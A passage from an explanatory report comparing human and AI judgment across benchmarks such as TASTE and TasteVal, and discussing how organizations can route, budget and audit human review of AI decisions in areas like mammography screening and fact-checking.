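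Biswas and colleagues tested their own system on 783 faults that an AI had planted in published papers. Another AI judged whether each review had identified the fault.

| Type of fault | Found with a single prompt | Found by the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
| Story | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |

The system was best at finding correctness errors and worst at finding problems with significance, which fits the complaints from AAAI-26. But no human reviewers took the test, and people might also find an exaggerated claim of importance harder to spot than a wrong equation. Some of the AI's weakness also came from how it put the review together, because the stage that looked for significance problems found 53% of them but the final review left some out.

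### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI can judge which research is worth doing. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety projects, three for each of 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

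Before the discussions, two researchers preferred the same proposal only 53% of the time, barely more often than chance. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only the pairs for which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least 2 points apart. They used that researcher's preference as the label and limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 pairs.

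The human estimate came from researchers who hadn't discussed the proposals with the person who set the label. Often none of them had scored both proposals, so the team compared one person's score for the first with another's score for the second. If the label favored proposal A over B, and one researcher had given A a 4 while another had given B a 3, that counted as agreement. Leaving out ties, these scores agreed with the labels 77% of the time.

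Claude Fable 5 did best of the 19 AI models, matching the labels 60% of the time. Kimi K3 matched 59%, Grok 4.5 matched 58%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did worst, with 41%.

Some of the models' difficulty may be easy to fix. In 18 of the pairs, both proposals answered the same question, and the models tended to favor the one that answered it better, although they were instructed to judge on other grounds. Hiding the question raised five models' average accuracy on those pairs by 17 points.

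The models also gave little weight to novelty. When Baig and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 which proposal in each pair was more novel, its ratings correlated with the researchers' labels at 0.51, but hardly at all with its own preferences. Those preferences closely followed its ratings of importance, which correlated with the labels at only 0.09. The model may misjudge importance, or the researchers may have rewarded novelty more than importance, and we can't tell which from the labels.

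### How much 92 pairs can show

On 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%. Fable 5 got about 55 right, compared with 46 expected from guessing. If all 19 models had guessed independently, there would have been about an even chance that at least one did that well. The models' actual average score was 52%.

Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, which is some evidence that it was not just guessing. But changing the instructions could matter as much as changing the model. In the main test, models had to predict a particular researcher's scores. When the team asked for the models' own opinions instead, Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, scored 62%.

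The human estimate is uncertain too. One researcher set about 40% of the labels. The team had to drop some pairs to meet the limit on appearances, and dropping different pairs at random would have given estimates from 70% to 82%. Baig and colleagues think their method slightly understates human agreement, because researchers use the scale differently. But they justified their filters by showing that the filters raised agreement in the same data, which could make the estimate too high.

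Four proposals appear in ten pairs each, so the 92 pairs are not independent. On the 52 pairs without those proposals, the human estimate falls to about 70% and Fable 5 scores 62%. Chance could easily produce an 8-point gap on so few pairs. Confirming a real gap of that size would take roughly 550 independent pairs.

The researchers and Fable 5 could probably both do better with more time. A reader of the *TASTE* announcement calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and noted that Fable 5 had used little computation and could not search the web.

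### Whether AI is worse at judging importance

Other research on scientific judgment gives mixed support to the idea that AI finds errors well but misjudges what matters. Consistent with this idea, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

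*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared proposals that AI models wrote from the literature available in 2025 with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The AI proposals matched the fields' broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This suggests that choosing what to work on is not AI's main weakness, because if it were, the proposals should have done worse on the broad directions than on the concrete approaches.

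This comparison also favors people. Researchers had probably begun much of the 2026 work before the end of 2025, and a proposal that nobody pursued counts as a miss even if it was better than the work they published.

Evidence that AI judges research poorly would not show that people judge it well. Baig and colleagues sorted 129 disagreements between the TASTE researchers by their main cause. In 26%, someone had misread a proposal or didn't know about earlier work. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about matters of fact, such as how well a technique would generalize. In another 21%, they gave different weights to importance, novelty and tractability. Discussion can correct a misreading, and experiments can test an expectation. But a disagreement about weights may have no right answer unless someone has the authority to set the aims, as the maintainers of a software project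 do.

In December 2025, the team also picked what it considered the best two of 40 AI-written proposals and entered them in a real selection round without revealing that an AI had written them. One came 37th out of 74 and the other came last. Two proposals are weak evidence, but the people running the round clearly disagreed with the team about the second one.

### Telling insight from agreement

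Anthropic's Alignment Science blog explains that the TASTE team had to use human judgment as the ground truth because the task is so hard to verify. Since people often disagree, the team looked for cases where they agree. But people can also agree because they follow the same fashion. If the ten researchers all liked proposals that used a popular method, they would agree with each other, and an AI that ignored the fashion would score near chance, whether or not the method was any good.

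*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models and 24 human experts eight problems in AI research and scored them by how well their experiments worked out. A separate AI did the coding for the models, so that their scores would depend on how they designed and interpreted experiments. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached the experts' level with less than half the computation (2.3 times as efficient, with a confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37). This was a demanding comparison, because the experts' level was the best human attempt at each problem. But Sherburn chose the problems, so the result is little evidence of whether humans or AI models would choose better problems.

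To test that, a funder could record which proposal in each pair the experts prefer and which the AI prefers, and then fund both. If it funded only the favorites, it wouldn't learn how the rejected projects would have turned out. Assessors who didn't know these preferences would later decide which project had achieved more. They would need a measure agreed in advance, such as whether a safety method still worked on later models, or their verdicts could reflect the same fashion.

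If the experts' favorites won 65% of the time and the AI's won half, the experts would have shown insight that the AI lacked. If both won half the time, the experts' agreement would reflect only shared taste. Reliably telling a 65% success rate from chance would take about 85 pairs, or 170 projects. The TASTE proposals are for four-month projects that can each spend up to $15,000 a month on computing, so the computing alone could cost about $10 million.

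An easier test would ask experts and AI to predict the results of experiments that researchers have finished but not yet published. This would show who better predicts what works, and differing expectations about what works were the most common single cause of disagreement among the TASTE researchers. The test would not show who better judges which results matter.

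## How the niches compare and how to route human attention

The nine bodies of evidence use different measures, so their gains can't be ranked on a single scale. The table shows the clearest candidate for a human niche in each. The gains are relative to leaving the same cases to the AI, except in code review, where researchers compared people with automated tests.

| Case | What marked the niche | Size | Gain from using people | Likely source of the advantage | Confirmed on new data? |
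|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening | High AI uncertainty | 61.9% of exams | 23.7 recalls per 1,000 instead of 52.8, for about as many cancers | Different errors | Yes, on other women at the same site |
| Chest X-rays | All eight models positive | 29.6% of patients | Between 1 more and 9 fewer right answers in 500 | Different errors | No |
| Fact-checking | Low AI confidence | 14.6% of sentences | 1.6 points | Different errors | Yes, with new raters, and in a second experiment |
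| Nine datasets | Low AI confidence | People alone right on 8.9% of questions | 0.4 points | Different errors | Tested on new questions, but could be chance |
| Moderation | Videos the AI flagged | About 64% of videos | About 8 points (calculated) | Different errors | No |
| Preference labels | Nearly identical replies | 67 disagreements in 412 pairs | About 4 points | Different errors (only the user has authority) | No |
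| Forecasting | Multiple-choice format | 9 of 99 questions | Under half a point of score | Unclear | Same direction in three rounds, but could be chance |
| Code review | Changes that passed the tests | 265 changes | Maintainers would reject about half | Missing information, authority over the project | No |
| Research proposals | Novelty and importance | 92 pairs | 77% agreement with the labels, against 60% | Insight or shared taste | No |

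Only breast screening and fact-checking produced a clear gain that held up on people or cases the researchers hadn't used to find it. In breast screening, the AI was weaker than a single radiologist. The best evidence on missing information comes from patients with gastrointestinal bleeding, where it was worth about 2 points, but nobody found a reliable way to tell which patients it would matter for.

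### What confidence and disagreement can find

If people review only the cases an AI is unsure about, they miss all of its confident errors. Shi and colleagues found that people were right and the AI wrong on 12.7% of 3,957 safety-related items, so routing exactly those items to people would have raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%. The routing methods they tested did not consistently improve accuracy.

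A person who judges a case separately may disagree with the AI even when the AI is confident, so disagreement can expose confident errors. But this requires a human judgment on every case. Using a second AI instead would take less human effort, but would probably be less useful. Shi and colleagues found that pairing either of two AI models with people gave a higher performance ceiling than pairing the models with each other.

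Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, studied a simple procedure for settling disagreements:

1. A person and an AI judge the case separately.
2. If they agree, their answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second person decides.

If everyone's errors are independent, and *h* is the accuracy of each person and *a* that of the AI, the procedure's accuracy is

**h² + 2ah(1 − h)**

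The first term covers cases where both people would be right, and the second covers cases where the AI and exactly one person would be right. If people are 80% accurate and the AI is 90% accurate, the combined accuracy is 92.8%, and a second person decides 26% of the cases. A majority vote of three people would be 89.6% accurate and need almost twice as many human judgments.

The procedure overturns the AI only when two people in a row disagree with it. In this example, that fixes 64 of the AI's errors and spoils 36 of its right answers across 1,000 cases. But people often make the same mistakes as each other. If the two people's errors had a correlation of 0.3, they would fix about 69 and spoil about 79, and accuracy would fall to 89%, below the AI's 90%.

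Real data looked more like the second calculation. Berger and colleagues reanalyzed six datasets on skin cancer, deepfake videos, criminal rearrest and world events. The procedure beat a three-person majority by 2.3 to 10.4 points with 28% to 44% fewer human judgments, but it was less accurate than the AI alone in all six. In five of them, people's answers correlated more closely with each other's than with the AI's. The procedure therefore isn't a dependable way to correct a stronger AI, but it suits organizations that already pay several people to judge each case or that need a person to approve every decision.

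### Letting people choose what to delegate

The person using an AI often decides which cases to give it. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) models this choice. In the model, a person sees only some features of each case, so cases that look alike to them form a category. They know from experience whether they or the AI does better in each category on average, and they delegate all of it or none of it. If the AI is better on most business trips but bad at a few, someone who can't tell which ones will delegate those few too.

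The model also implies that the most accurate AI isn't always the best one to delegate to. In one of the paper's examples, a person faces four equally common categories, handles one perfectly and delegates the other three. A designer can build the AI to do as well as possible on all four categories or only on the three it will receive. These are the average squared errors, calculated from the example's numbers:

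| | AI alone | Person and AI together |
|---|---|---|
| AI built for all four categories | 202 | 54.5 |
| AI built for the three it receives | 268 | 5.3 |

The second AI is worse alone but works much better with a person, because its designer didn't sacrifice performance on the AI's share of the cases to improve it on cases the person would handle anyway. So if people will still handle some of the cases, choosing an AI by its overall benchmark score could be a mistake.

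People can also delegate fairly well even when their timing is imperfect. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced trivia players worked with 16 AI systems in tournaments. On some questions, an AI teammate could answer without the players' approval, but the players could mute it for the rest of the game. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting. They captured an estimated 79% of what they could have gained with perfect foresight, although they muted at the best moment only 9% of the time.

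On other questions, the players answered first, then saw the answers of two AI teammates and gave a final answer. The players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and a randomly chosen AI teammate was right 59.4% of the time. The final answers were right 81.7% of the time, more than the 77.6% a team would have scored by always picking the right AI teammate when there was one. This is a rare case of people adding a lot to AI that outperformed them. But the question writers had targeted the different weaknesses of people and AI, so ordinary questions would probably leave less room for improvement.

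Players got only 52.3% of these decisions right when they went by the AI teammates' confidence, compared with 92.4% when they relied on their own knowledge of the subject. They became better at choosing between AI teammates that disagreed, which suggests that people need experience with an AI before they can delegate to it well.

An organization can have a program sort thousands of cases by the same threshold and let people override it, since they may notice something the program can't. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, the AI labeled 154,891 of the exams read with its support as normal. People still sent 8,032 of these for further discussion, and 20 of those women turned out to have cancer.

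### Spending 30 hours of human attention

People rarely have time for every case on which they could help. The gain rule gives the number of extra right answers in a class, but a planner also needs to know how long the cases take and how much harm each error does:

**harm averted per hour = cases × human lead × harm weight ÷ hours needed**

Here is an invented example with three classes and 30 hours to spend:

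| Class | Cases | Human lead | Minutes per case | Harm weight | Hours for the class | Harm averted per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 20 points | 6 | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| B | 1,000 | 3 points | 1 | 1 | 16.7 | 1.8 |
| C | 50 | 30 points | 30 | 10 | 25 | 6 |

Reviewing class C first takes 25 hours and averts 150 units of harm (50 × 0.30 × 10). The remaining 5 hours cover 50 class A cases and avert another 10 units.

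A planner who counted only corrected errors would do all of A and spend the remaining 10 hours on B. That would correct 58 errors instead of 25, but avert only 58 units of harm instead of 160. The choice depends on the harm weights, which are value judgments. Their exact values may not matter, because class C stays first as long as one of its errors does at least 3.4 times as much harm as an error in A.

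*Counting the Bandages* (2026) uses similar arithmetic to decide whether a check is worth doing. If checking a financial summary takes 27 minutes and a missed error would waste 10 hours, the check is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 4.5% (27 ÷ 600). This assumes the checker always finds the error. If the checker finds only half of errors, the chance must be above 9%.

### Auditing the cases left to the AI

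The plan above assigns no human time to the cases the AI decides alone. If nobody checks them, the organization won't notice the AI's confident errors or learn that it should have routed those cases to people. It can find such errors with a random audit, in which people judge a sample of these cases without seeing the AI's answers.

If the AI were wrong on 1% of cases, a random sample of 300 would have only a 4.9% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of containing no errors. Finding no errors in such a sample therefore rules out an error rate above 1% at 95% confidence. For *n* checks without an error, the upper limit is about 3 ÷ *n*. If the sample contained three errors, the true rate could be as high as about 2.6%.

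At 6 minutes each, 300 checks would use the entire 30-hour budget, so the organization might spread them over several months. It would need far more checks to guard against rare but serious errors. Among the mammograms that the AI labeled normal in the nationwide study, people found about one cancer per 7,700 exams. Ruling out a rate above one missed cancer in 5,000 would take about 15,000 checks that found no missed cancers.

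An audit's reliability also depends on how many errors the auditors catch. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. If auditors catch a third of errors, finding none in 300 checks rules out only error rates above 3%.

A simulation in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) suggests that people can reduce errors further by also reviewing cases the AI didn't flag. SNAP is the main US food assistance program. Even when the AI flagged every error of the kinds it could detect, reviewing only the flagged cases brought 21 jurisdictions to the target for payment errors. Adding ordinary review, which can find errors in unflagged cases, raised that number to 27.

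### Rare problems are easier to miss

The gain rule uses people's accuracy on a class of cases, but routing can change that accuracy by changing what people see. One well-documented effect is that people miss more problems when problems are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an early experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* cites a similar result for comparing faces, where people missed 25% of mismatches when half of the pairs were mismatched, but nearly 50% when a tenth were.

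*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 results from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became more reluctant to report one, but on average they were no worse at telling targets from everything else. The effect did not differ significantly between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the average effect may be too high.

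Having more people review each case doesn't necessarily help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous white blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51.1% of them, and majority votes of seven students missed even more. If most students would miss a cell, a majority vote of seven will usually miss it too.

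Epping and colleagues then tested remedies with 290 users of a medical labeling app. One in five of the unlabeled cells was cancerous. The app mixed in test images with known answers and told users whether they had judged those correctly. When half of the test images showed cancerous cells, instead of a fifth, users missed fewer of the unlabeled cancerous cells but raised more false alarms.

A better remedy was to ask people for probabilities instead of yes/no answers, then use the test images to correct each person's probabilities and the group's average. When a fifth of the test images were cancerous, the group missed about 9% of the cancerous cells this way, compared with 28% for yes/no votes. It raised false alarms on only about 3% of the healthy cells.

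A queue of suspicious cases can lead reviewers to catch more real problems but also raise more false alarms. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, gave radiologists 758 old mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. Reading without AI, the radiologists had a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 67%. Other radiologists who had read the same exams in ordinary screening had a sensitivity of 61% and a specificity of 98%. Some of this difference may have other causes, because the study's radiologists didn't have earlier images and their decisions couldn't lead to a recall.

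Radiologists' accuracy in ordinary screening may change once AI sends them only the difficult exams, so it is safer for a screening program to measure it again in the new queue. The program could also mix the audit cases into that queue without marking them, which would lower the share of suspicious exams and give readers some practice on ordinary ones.

### Whether skills fade

The evidence that people lose skills after working with AI is mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence. Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced doctors in Poland who used AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In the three months before they started using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4%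 of the colonoscopies they performed without AI. But their patients may have differed between the two periods.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors before, during and after their use of AI. The doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimeters in 29.7% of colonoscopies before they had AI and 30.0% after they lost it. After adjusting for differences between the doctors, but not between their patients, the odds of finding one were 5% lower afterwards, with a confidence interval from 18% lower to 11% higher. The Polish study estimated a 31% drop in the odds, which lies outside that interval. However, the two studies counted different growths, and the Norwegian trial was small enough that it could have missed a loss among particular doctors.

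Neither study tested routing. The doctors used AI as an aid and still saw the easy cases. Radiologists who stop reading ordinary mammograms might lose more skill, because they would get less practice recognizing what is normal, but we can't tell from these studies how much.

### Why reviewers leave AI errors uncorrected

Reviewers may also let an AI's mistakes stand because correcting them takes work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had chosen the figures and planted some errors. Some participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to enter the right one. Those who had to enter corrections missed more of the errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no lower.

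Participants who felt more positive about AI also missed more errors. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference.

The kind of error had the largest effect on how often people corrected it. They corrected 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required them to apply the instructions' definitions. People who check an AI's answers may therefore catch slips but miss many misunderstandings, unless they know the rules well.

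Reviewers can also skip checks for rational reasons. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who choose what to delegate and how carefully to check it, weighing their own effort against how much harm a mistake would do them. Small differences in workers' ability to spot errors can produce abrupt changes in behavior, such as from doing a task themselves to delegating it without any checks, even if they know exactly how accurate the AI is.

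The earlier example of a 27-minute check shows how the company's and the reviewer's incentives can differ. The company loses 10 hours if an error is missed, so it wants a check whenever the chance of an error is above 4.5%. If the reviewer loses only one hour, they have no reason to check until the chance is above 45%. To deal with this, the company could require the check and count it as part of the reviewer's paid work.

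### When to redraw the map

A map of human niches describes a particular AI, a particular group of people and a particular mix of cases. An organization should measure both judges again when any of these things happens:

- It changes the AI model, its instructions or its tools.
- It brings in new raters, or changes their training or what they see.
- The mix of cases shifts, for example because a new kind of scam appears.
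- An audit finds more errors than the current map predicts.

The earlier cases show how quickly findings about where people outperform AI can go out of date. In forecasting, people's lead on numeric questions had disappeared by the next comparison, and in fact-checking, unaided raters became more accurate from one wave to the next.

An organization can't tell from a new AI's overall accuracy whether its old map of where human review helps still works. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of cases for one system and 29.6% for the other.

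One reason to prefer niches where people have a large lead is that the lead takes less time to re-measure. In class A of the budget example, suppose that exactly one of the two judges is right on 40% of the cases. People would then need to judge about 75 cases, or 7.5 hours of work, for an 80% chance of confirming their 20-point lead. In class B, even if exactly one judge is right on only 10% of the cases, confirming the 3-point lead with the same probability would take about 870 of the 1,000 cases, or 14.5 hours. If the AI changes every few months, an organization could spend most of its time for class B checking whether people should still judge those cases.
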